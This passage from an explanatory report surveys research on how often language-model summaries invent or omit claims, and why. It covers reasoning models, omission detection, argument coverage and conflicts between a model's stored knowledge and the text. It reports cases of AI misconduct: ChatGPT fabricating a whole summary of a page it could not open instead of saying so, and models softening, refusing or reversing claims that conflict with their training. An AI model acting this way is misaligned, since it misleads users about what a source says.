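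Limiting the length of summaries reduced unfaithfulness for some models but not all in *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026). With the limit, unfaithfulness fell from 9.0% to 5.6% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model and from 1.2% to 1.0% for ALLaM, a model specialised in Arabic. It rose from 15.7% to 18.2% for Jais-70B, another model built for Arabic. The paper acknowledges that a shorter text has fewer places for mistakes, so Llama's improvement doesn't show that it makes fewer errors for a given length of text. The Jais result suggests that shortening a summary can also introduce errors.

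### Do reasoning models add more?

Several models with rates above 10% on the new articles are reasoning models. If they also write longer summaries, length might explain their high rates. Vectara's announcement gives no summary lengths for the new articles, but the August 2025 results list lengths for the short documents. The table pairs models that reason little or not at all with related models, or settings of the same model, that reason more.

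| Less reasoning | Average words | Rate | More reasoning | Average words | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78 | 1.5% | o3 | 78 | 6.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 88 | 3.9% | DeepSeek-R1 | 77 | 14.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68 | 3.0% | QwQ-32B-Preview | 202 | 16.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 98 | 4.4% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 100 | 4.5% |
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 84 | 4.9% | GPT-5, high effort | 96 | 1.4% |

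Length cannot explain the gap between GPT-4o and o3. If the two models were equally accurate per claim, then by the formula o3's summaries would need almost five times as many claims, but they contain the same number of words. DeepSeek-R1 wrote shorter summaries than DeepSeek-V3 but had a far higher rate. Length may matter for QwQ, whose summaries were three times as long as Qwen2.5's. Tripling the number of claims would raise a rate of 3.0% to about 8.7%, which would account for a little under half of the actual rise.

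The last two rows of the table make it hard to generalise about reasoning. Thinking made practically no difference to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-5 wrote longer summaries at high effort than at minimal effort, and HHEM flagged the longer ones much less often.

In *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?*, Vectara tested whether R1's reasoning was causing its hallucinations. Its researchers put the reasoning R1 had written for each article into V3's prompt and had V3 write the summary. V3's hallucination rate fell slightly, from 3.9% to 3.3%, although it should have risen if the reasoning was at fault. Telling V3 to think step by step lowered the rate further, to 1.5%.

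The researchers then randomly picked 50 articles for which HHEM had flagged one model's summary and passed the other's. Five people read all 100 summaries and found hallucinations in 65 of them, 46 by R1 and 19 by V3. HHEM had flagged only 50.

The annotators also marked which hallucinations were "benign", the FaithBench label for additions that a reader would accept. R1 had 33 summaries with benign additions, and V3 had seven. R1 had 13 with more serious hallucinations, and V3 had 12. One article described the television show *Weekly Idol* and named its two hosts, and R1 added that the show was South Korean. Another said police found plants in "an elaborate grow house", which R1 called a "cannabis grow house".

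So R1's high rate in this sample came largely from true additions. Vectara says R1 "overhelps" by adding background the user did not ask for, possibly because of how DeepSeek trained it. Vectara notes that its choice of articles may have inflated the share of benign cases. It also has an interest in the result, since the same post recommends its own HHEM over judge models, which mostly missed R1's additions. A judge with a simple prompt agreed with the annotators on only 14% of R1's summaries, while HHEM agreed on 88%.

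Other studies are also inconclusive. Yuan and Zhang compared GPT-4.1 with three reasoning models, o1, o3 and GPT-5, on 100 texts from each of eight collections, including news, online posts, scientific papers and chapters of novels. GPT-5 scored highest for faithfulness on both automatic checkers. Human raters agreed, giving it 4.42 out of 5 for faithfulness against 4.22 for GPT-4.1 with an ordinary prompt, but found it the least concise of the five systems they rated.

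When Yuan and Zhang raised GPT-5's reasoning effort from minimal to high, its faithfulness scores fell. The opposite happened on Vectara's short documents. The texts may explain the difference, because Yuan and Zhang ran this part of the study on how-to articles, scientific papers and tables of results instead of news. They also used different checkers. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, they found no steady trend. On news stories, one checker scored its faithfulness at 0.49 with no reasoning, 0.62 with a little and 0.53 with more.

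*A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026) tested 28 models on conversations, including media interviews and medical consultations. Reasoning models included more of the important content and were more concise than other models of similar size, but reasoning also raised the risk of hallucination.

Reasoning seems to help models choose what to include in a summary more reliably than it helps them stay faithful to the source. Whether it makes them invent more claims depends on the model, the amount of reasoning and the text. Users therefore cannot tell from the label "reasoning model" whether a summary of an essay will be more or less faithful.

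### When people who know the source do the judging

Automatic checkers can process thousands of summaries, but an author knows the text better. In *Reading Subtext*, Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked writers to judge summaries of their own short stories. The stories had never appeared online, so the models could not have learned about them in training. GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 70B each made faithfulness errors in over half of their summaries.

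These models are several generations old, and the rate for current ones is probably lower. Stories are also harder to summarise than most essays in some respects, because much of the meaning lies in subtext and the events may be out of order. Writers also know what they intended, so they may count it as an error when a summary misses a meaning that other readers would not have found in the text. Even so, a rate above 50% is far higher than the low single digits for Vectara's short documents, and the age of the models is unlikely to be the only reason. A summary of a short news article can mostly condense its sentences, but a summary of a story has to interpret what happens. A summary of an argument also requires interpretation when some of the reasons are unstated.

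Journalists have run larger tests on news. In February 2025 the BBC published a study of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. BBC News describes the task as summarising 100 news stories. Journalists expert in each story's subject rated the answers and found significant problems in 51% of them. Of the answers that cited BBC content, 19% introduced factual errors, such as wrong dates and numbers.

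The assistants also got quotations wrong. Of the quotations they attributed to BBC articles, 13% were either altered or missing from the article. The sample was small. According to Kowatek's *Over half of LLM-written news summaries have “significant issues”*, a repost of a press report on the study, the 13% represents eight quotations out of 62, which is compatible with a true rate between about 7% and 23%. Even 7% would be worrying, because readers take quotation marks to mean the author's exact words. But a false quotation is the easiest kind of invented claim to catch, because anyone with the source can search it for the quoted phrase.

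Opinion presented as fact is harder to spot. The journalism trade publication Press Gazette quotes Deborah Turness, then chief executive of BBC News, as saying that AI assistants "do not discern between facts and opinion in news coverage" and tend to add their own opinions. This mistake could affect nearly every sentence of an essay, whereas in a news report it affects only the occasional quoted politician or columnist. For example, "Late fines defeat the library's purpose" is the author's judgment, and a summary that states it without attribution presents it as fact.

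The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC followed this with a larger study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists evaluated more than 3,000 responses from the same four assistants, and the EBU (2025) gives these results:

- 45% of the responses had at least one significant problem.
- 31% had serious problems with sources, such as missing or misleading attributions.
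- 20% had major problems of accuracy, including invented details and outdated information.

Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its responses, mostly because of poor sourcing. The results were somewhat better than the BBC's earlier ones.

The totals of 51% and 45%, which news organisations quote most often, are poor estimates of how often a chatbot invents claims about a text the user has supplied. The assistants were answering questions about the news and citing articles, so they could pick the wrong article, an old one or none at all. Pasting a whole essay into the chat removes most of those risks. The 20% figure for accuracy is more relevant, but it still includes outdated information. Broadcasters also have a stake in the outcome, since they compete with the assistants for readers. However, their journalists knew the stories well, so they were better able to spot errors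 that would look plausible to other readers.

### Editorials, speeches and student essays

No evaluation from 2025 or 2026 appears to report how often current models invent claims when they summarise whole short essays, editorials, debate speeches or student writing. The available rates come from other kinds of text, and the differences could make errors on essays rarer or more common. An essay is short and the user usually supplies all of it, which should make errors rarer than on Vectara's long articles or in the broadcasters' tests. But its author may leave premises unstated or describe an opponent's view at length, and in either case a model can misreport the argument without getting any facts wrong.

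A useful study would have to be fairly large. If a model invented something in 5% of its summaries, a researcher who tested it on 50 essays would have about an 8% chance of finding no errors. Measuring that rate to within two percentage points would take around 450 essays. Having writers judge summaries of their own work, as Subbiah and colleagues did with stories, would make each verdict more reliable, but a study of that size would be expensive.

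## Which parts of an argument do summaries leave out, and why?

To find out what a summary has left out, a checker has to start from the source, list its important atomic claims, and look for each of them in the summary. The share that appears there is the summary's coverage:

coverage = important source claims that the summary reports correctly ÷ all important source claims

Suppose all six claims of the library essay count as important. The faulty summary reports two of them correctly, claim 1 (the 1%) and claim 6 (the conclusion), so its coverage is 2/6, or 33%. Deleting its two bad claims would raise its precision to 100% but leave its coverage at 2/6, with the central premise still missing.

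The coverage score depends on who lists the claims. Someone who thinks the 1% is a side issue would leave out claim 1, and the faulty summary would then cover one claim out of five, or 20%. The score also weights every claim equally. "A rule that keeps people away defeats the library's purpose, so the library should end late fines" reports claims 4 and 6, so it also scores 2/6, but it is a much better summary than the faulty one because it gives one of the author's reasons. A coverage score is therefore most useful alongside a list of the missing claims.

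### How complete are ordinary summaries?

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *UniSumEval*, scored summaries of 225 texts of nine kinds, including news stories, how-to articles, government reports and meetings. GPT-4-turbo drafted a list of "key facts" for each text, other models removed some by vote, and paid annotators confirmed the rest. The annotators then marked which key facts a reader could infer from each summary. Lee and colleagues call the percentage of key facts that could be inferred "completeness", which is a form of coverage.

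The nine models that wrote the summaries, such as GPT-4-turbo and Claude 2.1, are now several generations old. On average, 91% of a summary's sentences were faithful, but the summary covered only 50% of the key facts. GPT-4-turbo covered the most key facts, 66%, and 97% of its sentences were faithful. The researchers picked texts likely to provoke invented claims, so the gap between faithfulness and coverage might be wider on ordinary texts.

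Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, found a similar gap with newer models. On English texts, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 86% to 89% for faithfulness but only 50% to 55% for completeness. Their collection, MSumBench, uses different categories of key fact for different kinds of text, such as background, main arguments, supporting examples, counterarguments and conclusions for an interview.

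A summary has to leave something out, so omitting half of the key facts is not necessarily a fault. Two specialists compared MSumBench's lists of key facts with lists made by UniSumEval's method and preferred MSumBench's 75% of the time, so a different list could easily have produced a different score. Min, Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their lists ignore the purpose of the summary. A reader who wants to know what an essayist proposes needs different facts from one who wants to judge the evidence.

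### Why an omission is hard to spot

Omissions are harder to check for than invented claims because they leave no text to examine. To measure how much this matters, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, took 80 human-written meeting summaries and made a second version of each that lacked one fact, such as a qualification or the reason for a decision. A checker then had to tell the versions apart.

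AUROC is the probability that a checker gives a randomly chosen incomplete summary a higher omission score than a randomly chosen complete one. Guessing gives 0.5. The best existing method tested, an entailment model, reached 0.640. Asking Qwen2.5-14B eight times whether a summary omitted anything and counting the yes answers gave 0.552, little better than guessing.

Their own method changes the source instead of searching the summary. In the library essay, it might replace "poorer families" with "older readers". A language model then calculates how probable the existing summary is, token by token, with each version of the essay in its prompt:

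change = average log-probability given the original essay − average log-probability given the altered essay

If the summary mentions poorer families, the altered essay makes that summary much less probable. The faulty summary does not mention them, so its probability should hardly change. This method scored between 0.764 and 0.825 across four different models. Some of that success came from shared wording, and the scores fell to about 0.6 after the researchers subtracted the effect of rephrasing the fact. Someone also has to choose which fact to test, so a reader can't use the method to find out which premise to look for.

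Lin and Welch (2026) report in *OmitEHR* that omission is now the most common failure found in evaluations of patient-record summaries. Their detector learned from clinicians' past summaries which sentences in the notes usually matter, and it predicted these sentences better than a judge model did. This approach suits hospitals because they have years of human summaries of similar documents, but few readers of essays have such an archive.

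### Arguments in court opinions and scientific papers

General lists of key facts do not show whether an argument has survived. ARC, the scoring method by Elaraby and Litman, does so by starting from passages that people have labelled with their role in an argument. It uses two collections:

- **Court opinions.** There are 1,049 Canadian opinions, with an average length of 4,382 words. The roles are issues (the legal questions), reasons (the justifications for the decision) and conclusions (the rulings).
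- **Scientific papers.** There are 40 papers on computer graphics, with an average length of 6,505 words. The roles are the authors' own claims, background claims from earlier work, and data. ARC uses only the passages that annotators rated most relevant to a summary.

GPT-4o splits each important passage into atomic facts, and an entailment model removes any that the passage does not support. In one court opinion, a father applied to have the mother cited for contempt for denying him access. GPT-4o wrote that the father had "applied for denial of access", and the entailment model removed this claim.

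A judge model then compares each remaining fact with the summary. It labels the fact "supported", "missing" if a reader could not infer it from the summary, or "non-factual" if the summary contradicts or misrepresents it. Two averages produce the score:

coverage of a passage = supported facts in the passage ÷ all facts in the passage

ARC score = sum of the coverage of all important passages ÷ number of important passages

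Suppose an annotator marks three passages in the library essay: the point about revenue (claim 1), the argument about access (claims 2, 3 and 4) and the proposal (claims 5 and 6). For the faulty summary, the judge should label claims 1 and 6 as supported and claims 2, 3 and 4 as missing. It should label claim 5, about lost books, as non-factual because the summary states that the library should stop charging for anything. The three passages have coverage of 1, 0 and 0.5, so the ARC score is 0.5.

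That is higher than the simple coverage of 0.33, because the single claim about revenue counts as much as the whole argument about access. The invented claim about studies doesn't affect the score, because it matches no fact in the essay.

Elaraby and Litman tested ARC on 90 summaries of court opinions. Two legal experts had rated each summary from 1 to 4 for how many of the important arguments it covered. The researchers dropped three summaries on which the experts differed by more than one point. On the other 87, ARC's Kendall's tau with the experts' average rating was 0.465. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs of summaries that ARC and the experts ranked in the same order, minus the share they ranked in opposite orders. If there were no ties, 0.465 would mean that ARC ranked about 73% of pairs in the same order as the experts did.

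ROUGE-1, which only counts shared words, had a tau of 0.391, which corresponds to agreement on about 70% of pairs on the same assumption. ARC is therefore only slightly better at ranking summaries. Its main advantage is that it shows which arguments a summary left out and which ones the summary got wrong.

Elaraby and Litman tested eight open models with up to 14 billion parameters. They asked for summaries as long as the human-written ones, without mentioning arguments in the prompt. The table gives results for five of the models, with GPT-4o as the judge. The figures for court opinions come from a sample of 100.

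| Summaries by | ARC score, court opinions | Facts missing, court opinions | Facts misreported, court opinions | ARC score, papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.986 | not given | not given | 0.838 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.677 | 35.7% | 2.0% | 0.772 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.676 | 35.5% | 2.0% | 0.799 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.641 | 40.1% | 2.1% | 0.749 |
| Mistral 8B | 0.554 | 46.8% | 3.0% | 0.669 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.451 | 56.3% | 4.6% | 0.674 |

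The gap between models and people on court opinions is probably exaggerated. The list of important arguments appears to come from the human summaries, so those summaries were bound to score close to 1. A second lawyer summarising the same opinion independently would surely have chosen some different arguments. The comparison on papers is fairer because annotators rated the importance of passages in the papers themselves. On these papers, the best model came within 0.04 of the human score.

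Even so, that model's summaries of the papers left out 33.5% of the important facts. ARC averages over passages, so a fact in a long passage counts for less than one in a short passage, and models may leave out more from the long ones.

In the sample of court opinions, the eight models omitted between 12 and 19 important facts for every one they misreported. Part of this imbalance comes from the method. ARC checks only whether summaries preserve the important facts, so invented claims don't affect the count unless they contradict those facts. The ratio therefore shows that models omit important points much more often than they misreport them, but not that omissions outnumber invented claims.

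To compare roles, Elaraby and Litman calculated a bias score, which is higher when summaries cover a role poorly:

bias = (1 − coverage of the role) ÷ log(1 + the role's share of all arguments in the source)

The division adjusts for how common each role is. In the court opinions, conclusions had the lowest bias, so summaries preserved them better than issues and reasons. This was still true when the researchers compared only passages of similar length, and when they used only opinions with nearly all their arguments near the beginning or end. In the papers, models covered background claims least well, although the adjustment for frequency accounts for part of that.

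A summary that gives an argument's conclusions without the reasons for them is particularly misleading for readers who want to assess the argument, because they learn what the author recommends but have to guess why.

### Newer models

The models in the ARC study date from 2024, and the texts are five to eight times as long as an 800-word essay. In *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization*, Elaraby, Elhady and Litman (2026) repeated the test on all 1,049 court opinions with newer models, asking for summaries of about 250 words. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, scored 0.742, and Qwen3-14B scored 0.738. The best of the 2024 models had scored 0.725 on the same opinions, so the improvement was slight if the judges in the two studies were equally strict.

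Omissions were still more common than misreported facts, but by a smaller margin. Qwen3-8B left out 30% of the facts and misreported 12%, a ratio of about 2.5 to one. The difference may come from the judge as well as the models, which is another reason not to rely on the exact ratio.

A model's omissions can change how acceptable a proposal looks. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026) scores debate summaries by working out which arguments support or attack each provision of a policy, and how acceptable those arguments make it. The scores varied most for one provision of a European Parliament resolution on the internal market and globalisation. Claude Haiku's summary included one argument against that provision. The summary by Claude Sonnet, a larger model, included that argument in a substantially fuller set.

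None of these tests includes the strongest models of late 2026 or whole essays of 800 words. Whether the results apply to essays depends on why the omissions happen.

### Position in the text

Models might overlook the middle of a long text. When Elaraby and Litman traced each summary's sentences back to the source, they found that models drew mostly on the beginning and the end. In court opinions, coverage tended to be lower when the important arguments came later. The correlations ranged from −0.09 to −0.37, depending on the model and the judge that scored the summaries, so the arguments' average position accounts for at most 14% of the variation in coverage (0.37 squared). This may understate the effect, because a straight-line correlation is a poor measure of a pattern that is high at both ends and low in the middle. Position made little difference in the research papers.

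Wan, Vig and colleagues (2025), in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, found that summaries were generally less faithful when they covered the middle of the source. This is only indirect evidence about omission. They matched each summary sentence to the part of the source that best supported it, a step they designed to exclude the effect of coverage, so a summary that left out the middle entirely would lose no points for it.

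The shortest texts in the study were groups of five scientific documents, about 805 words per group. The researchers moved the most important documents to different positions and had GPT-4o summarise each arrangement. The summaries' faithfulness was 67.6% when the important documents came first, 62.1% when they were in the middle and 68.2% when they came last. So position can matter even in a text as short as an essay, although five separate documents are less connected than five parts of one argument. On two collections of long scientific papers, GPT-4o did slightly better when the important sections were in the middle.

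Position bias should therefore be weaker in an 800-word essay than in a 4,000-word court opinion, though it may not disappear. It would also be hard to recognise, because other habits can produce the same result. The faulty library summary keeps the essay's first and last claims, which fits position bias, but a model that tends to keep conclusions would also keep the last claim.

### The length limit

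A short summary of a long text has to leave out a lot. In UniSumEval, summaries of articles and other prose texts under about 900 words had an average completeness of 67%, compared with 32% for longer ones. GPT-4-turbo's summaries scored 79% on the short texts and 45% on the long ones.

The lists of key facts averaged about eight candidates for short texts and 14 for long ones, so GPT-4-turbo's percentages correspond to roughly six key facts in both cases. This is only an estimate, because the averages include conversations and some candidates that annotators later rejected. But it suggests that the model conveyed about the same number of points regardless of the text's length. Most 800-word essays have no more main points than that.

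Lack of space does not fully explain what summaries of court opinions leave out either. The human summaries included nearly all the listed arguments, and the researchers asked the models for summaries of the same length. Elaraby and Litman also checked what share of the facts in each model's summaries were on the list of important ones. It ranged from 88% for Qwen2.5-14B to 46% for the smallest Llama model. More than half of the facts in that Llama model's summaries were therefore not on the list, even though the model left out important arguments.

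The faulty summary of the library essay makes four claims in 27 words. The essay's argument fits in 23: "Late fines keep poorer families away from a library meant for everyone, so it should end them but still charge for lost books." This version states claims 2, 5 and 6, gives most of claim 3 and implies claim 4, so a generous checker would put its coverage at 5/6. It omits only the revenue figure, which the argument doesn't need.

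The length limit should matter much less for an essay than for a court opinion, unless the user asks for a single sentence. If a 100-word summary of an 800-word essay leaves out the central premise, it probably includes something less important instead.

### What models treat as important

Models may rank content by importance differently from people. Trienes, Schlötterer and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, tested this with 13 models and four collections of texts. They asked each model to summarise the same text at several lengths and tracked which questions a reader could still answer from each summary. The content that remains in the shortest summaries is what the model treats as most important.

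For the library essay, the test might use summaries of 10, 25 and 50 words. If all three contained the answer to "What should the library do?" but only the longest contained the answer to "Whom do fines keep away?", the model would be prioritizing the conclusion over the reason. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) applies a similar test to models' answers to questions on contested topics.

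Trienes and colleagues found that language models' priorities about what to include in a summary were generally consistent across model families and sizes but matched human judgments only weakly. A second chatbot may therefore omit the same premise as the first, so agreement between two summaries is weak evidence that they kept the right points. They also found that asking models what is important does not reveal the priorities that guide their summaries. A model might name the central premise correctly when asked and still leave it out of a summary.

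Telling models to focus on the key arguments had mixed results in the ARC study. The instruction raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on court opinions from 0.676 to 0.703, but slightly lowered the scores of both Llama models tested. On scientific papers, it lowered the scores of all four models tested, with Qwen2.5-7B falling from 0.799 to 0.754. In the later study by Elaraby and colleagues, reasoning before answering barely changed Qwen3-8B's score (0.654 with reasoning, 0.658 without).

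Training had a much larger effect. Elaraby and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on summaries that Qwen3-14B had written of 1,000 other court opinions. Its score rose from 0.658 to 0.781, higher than Qwen3-14B's. Neither the model's size nor the length limit had increased, so they can't fully explain its earlier omissions, at least some of which came from how it selected material.

There is no obvious reason why this cause should be weaker in a short essay, since a model that ranks conclusions above reasons can do so with six sentences as easily as with 6,000 words. However, Trienes and colleagues did not test essays specifically, and a short text has fewer points to choose between, so a mistaken ranking may lead the model to omit fewer important ones.

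### Volume and importance

The IT architect Gerben Wierda argued in 2024 that chatbots only shorten texts rather than summarise them. In his view, they treat the amount of text on a topic as a measure of its importance, so a topic that fills many paragraphs gets a large share of the summary. Someone who understood the text might instead give most of the space to a single decisive sentence.

Court opinions allow a rough test of the idea that models cover each part of a text in proportion to its length. Labelled arguments make up 7.7% of the opinions' text but 66.5% of the human summaries. A program that shortened every part equally would give the arguments about 21 words of a 273-word summary, which would hardly be enough to cover two-thirds of the important facts, as the better models did. These models therefore don't select strictly by length. The idea that length influences their selection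 without determining it fits the evidence better. Elaraby and Litman found that the length of the arguments explained part of the difference in coverage between roles, but conclusions were still covered better after an adjustment for length.

The amount of text given to a point is a much better guide to its importance in a collection of many people's arguments than in a single essay. Altemeyer, Eger and colleagues (2025), in *Argument Summarization and its Evaluation in the Era of Large Language Models*, tested systems that reduce a large set of one-sentence arguments to a short list of key points. The arguments in each set take the same side of one question, such as whether the United States is a good country to live in. GPT-4o-mini counted how many points from a reference list each system had found, and its scores correlated with those of human annotators at up to 0.77.

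The best systems, both using Qwen3-32B, covered 94% of the reference points in one collection and 92% in the other. A system using Llama 3.3 70B, which tended to write fragments such as "Offers freedom", scored lowest, at 71% and 64%. These percentages somewhat overstate coverage, because the researchers reported each system at its best settings and removed any argument that did not match exactly one reference point.

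Coverage is so much higher here than for court opinions partly because the task is easier. The aim is to find the points that most of the arguments share, so a point that comes up 30 times is important by definition, and a system that picks the most frequent points will usually be right. The arguments also don't depend on each other, so leaving one out doesn't undermine the rest. *ArgCMV* (2025) uses material closer to an essay, namely series of comments in which a single Reddit user develops a line of reasoning. Its instructions to the model include a note that different parts of a series may contain different key points.

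An essayist, by contrast, may state the decisive premise only once and spend most of the essay on an anecdote or an opponent's view. If models give more weight to points that take up more text, that tendency should therefore not weaken just because an essay is short. In the library essay, the central premise takes up nine words. Three more paragraphs about the town's accounts would not change the argument, but they would make a model with this tendency more likely to report it as an argument about money.

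## Why do models state things the author never wrote?

A chatbot sometimes invents the contents of an article because it never received the text. In May 2024 Nilay Patel, editor of the technology site The Verge, pasted the web address of one of his own articles into ChatGPT, running the GPT-4o model, and asked for a summary. ChatGPT made up the entire summary. The software developer Simon Willison explains in *Nilay Patel reports a hallucinated ChatGPT summary of his own article* that The Verge's robots.txt file, which lists the pages automated visitors may not open, barred ChatGPT's browser from the whole site. ChatGPT therefore had little more to work from than the address, which for a news article often contains words from the headline. Willison argues that ChatGPT should have replied that it could not open the page.

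A model that misreads an essay will usually still report details that nobody could guess from the title. A poor summary of the library essay might get the conclusion wrong but mention the 1% or the charge for lost books. A summary written from the web address alone would probably contain the conclusion and some common arguments about fines, but nothing specific to this author.

A reader can check whether the chatbot had the article by asking it to quote one sentence each from the beginning, middle and end, then searching the article for them. If none of the three is there, the chatbot probably never had the text. A single wrong quotation is weaker evidence, because a chatbot can also misquote a text it does have. A better test is to paste in the full text and ask again several times. If the invented claims disappear, the chatbot probably made them up because it couldn't access the article.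 Patel's experience is one case from 2024, though, and doesn't show how often current chatbots respond to a blocked page this way.

Errors made when the whole text is in the prompt need other explanations, and the evidence for these varies. There is good evidence that training data, source texts and the internal workings of models affect faithfulness, because researchers have altered them and found that summaries became more or less faithful. The explanation for errors late in a summary rests mostly on correlation. The idea that models invent claims in summaries because tests reward guessing is still a conjecture.

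### Training on unsupported summaries

A model trained on summaries that add outside material may learn to add it too. In the BBC collection that Maynez and colleagues studied, 73% of the journalists' summaries contained material that wasn't in the article. The four models trained on such summaries added material in 63% to 72% of theirs. But only 7% of the journalists' summaries misrepresented something from the article, compared with 17% to 20% of the models' summaries. Imitation could therefore explain the models' additions, but not most of their misrepresentations. Maynez and colleagues also blame weaknesses in the models.

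That comparison shows only a correlation, because all four models learned from the same kind of examples. In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024) changed the examples. They took 100 summaries that doctors at a Boston hospital had written for patients, and two medical students near the end of their training marked everything that was not supported by the clinical notes each summary was based on. The doctors often had good reason to include these details, because they knew things about the patient that they had recorded elsewhere or not at all. A model trained on their summaries can learn to include such details too, even though it is given only the notes.

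The researchers then made a second version of the same 100 summaries, removing or replacing the unsupported statements. They trained one copy of Llama 2 70B on each version and had both copies summarise the same 20 new notes. The students marked the new summaries without knowing which model had written them.

| Model and examples | Invented claims per summary | Key facts missing per summary |
|---|---|---|
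| Llama 2 70B, trained on 100 original summaries | 2.60 | 3.77 |
| Llama 2 70B, trained on 100 cleaned summaries | 1.55 | 3.73 |
| GPT-4, 5 original summaries in the prompt | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4, 5 cleaned summaries in the prompt | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4, no examples | 0.45 | 0.82 |

Llama 2 invented 40% fewer claims after training on the cleaned set, and its summaries were about as long and complete as before. Chance could explain a good part of the drop, because there were only 20 summaries per model and they varied widely. The change for GPT-4, 14 invented claims against eight, is even less certain. Still, the experiment is better evidence than a correlation, because the two copies of Llama 2 differed only in their training examples.

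The notes used in the study averaged 552 words, about the length of a short essay. Even with the cleaned examples, Llama 2 produced 31 invented claims in 20 summaries, so something else must also have contributed. Current chatbots learn from far more varied material, most of which their developers don't publish, so nobody outside the companies can say how much this cause still matters.

### Stored knowledge and the prompt

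Models learn a great deal in training about the subjects that essays discuss, and this information can override what an author wrote. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026), a paper on how models respond to expressions of belief, summarises earlier experiments in which models answering factual questions often repeated memorised facts even when the prompt contradicted them.

Song, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Entity-level Factual Adaptiveness of Fine-tuning based Abstractive Summarization Models*, tested for the same effect in summaries by changing a single name. They looked for news articles in which a model could already guess a name from the preceding words of the summary, without seeing the article. They then replaced that name throughout the article, as in Rupert Grint for Daniel Radcliffe, and measured how much less probable the correct name became:

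gap = P(original name | original article, summary so far) − P(new name | altered article, summary so far)

A gap of 0 would mean the model followed the altered article as readily as the original. PEGASUS, a summarising model that predates ChatGPT, had an average gap on BBC articles of 0.55 when the new name was fairly plausible in context and 0.63 when it was among the least plausible. On articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, whose summaries stay closer to the article's wording, the gaps were 0.24 and 0.30.

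The gaps would be smaller for ordinary articles, because Song and colleagues chose names the model could guess. But the two versions of each article differed only in the name, so the name must have caused the difference. When the researchers trained PEGASUS on altered articles, the gap on a similar test fell from 0.73 to 0.13, so training can remove most of this tendency, at least for names.

In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) created 940 pairs of texts, averaging 264 words, that present a claim as the conclusion of a large study. The texts in each pair were identical except that one made a claim models generally accept and the other made a conflicting claim. They asked 22 models, some of them different training stages of the same model, to summarise the texts. A judge model then decided whether each summary reported the claim as written. Adding a clearly separate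 disclaimer did not count as an error.

All the models were less faithful to the conflicting texts, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. The gap was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was faithful to 99% of the texts it agreed with and 67% of the conflicting ones.

Only some of these failures involve stating something the author never wrote. A summary that reverses a claim does this, but the study also counted refusals and softened wording, such as "claims" where the text had "confirmed". Refusals were Claude's most common failure on texts about sensitive subjects such as health misinformation and social bias. In a summary of an essay, "the author claims" is often correct attribution, so the figures probably overstate how often models would misreport an essay.

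The researchers also gave seven models 328 real social media posts containing health misinformation. When the models received a plain request, between 37% and 46% of the summaries were unfaithful, mostly because they softened the claim. Of the 4,592 summaries in this part of the study, including those the models wrote after reasoning, only two reversed the claim without saying so. Zahraei and colleagues suggest that the posts made their claims less forcefully than the invented studies did.

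The effect also depends on the subject. When the researchers asked 19 open models a question about each text instead of requesting a summary, the average gap was 31 points on the sensitive subjects, 9.5 on ordinary facts and mathematics, and 0.5 on political, moral and unsettled scientific questions. Models therefore seem to alter a claim mainly when training has given them a firm answer that conflicts with it.

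### Copying and recall inside the model

In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) looked for this competition inside Llama 2 7B, an early open chat model. Models like this process text in layers, with two main kinds of component. Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another, and some of them, called copying heads, copy words from the prompt. Feed-forward networks add information stored in the weights.

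The researchers used human-labelled responses from RAGTruth, some of which are news summaries. For each attention head, they measured how similar the generated words were to the parts of the prompt the head attended to. For each feed-forward network, they measured how much it changed the prediction of the next token.

In the unsupported responses, 1,006 of the model's 1,024 attention heads showed less similarity to the prompt, and the feed-forward networks in the later layers changed the predictions more. The measure itself partly explains the first result, because unsupported words tend to resemble the source less, whatever caused them.

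Sun and colleagues therefore interfered with the model directly, adding noise to the attention of the copying heads and, separately, amplifying the later feed-forward networks. Both changes altered the probability of faithful responses much more than the same changes to other components did. The researchers then strengthened the copying heads and weakened the feed-forward networks whenever their measurements indicated a high risk of unsupported content. GPT-4o rated the resulting text somewhat more truthful.

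These interventions show that the components affect faithfulness, but not that they cause every invented claim. A detector based on the two measurements gave an unsupported response a higher risk score than a supported one in 73% to 82% of random pairs, depending on the Llama model and detector version. The analysis also suggests that the heads usually attended to the right part of the prompt, and that the model more often lost the information in later steps.

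Newer models may have a similar weakness. Zahraei and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity in Gemma 3 27B that distinguished texts that conflicted with the model's stored knowledge from texts that agreed with it. In a test on 30 texts, removing this pattern corrected 11 of the 12 unfaithful summaries.

How the prompt presents a text may also matter. Chat models receive their input with markers that separate the user's words from the model's. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that popular open chat models give less attention to a text when the markers label it as the user's, as they normally do when someone pastes an essay into a chatbot.

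### "Studies show" in the library summary

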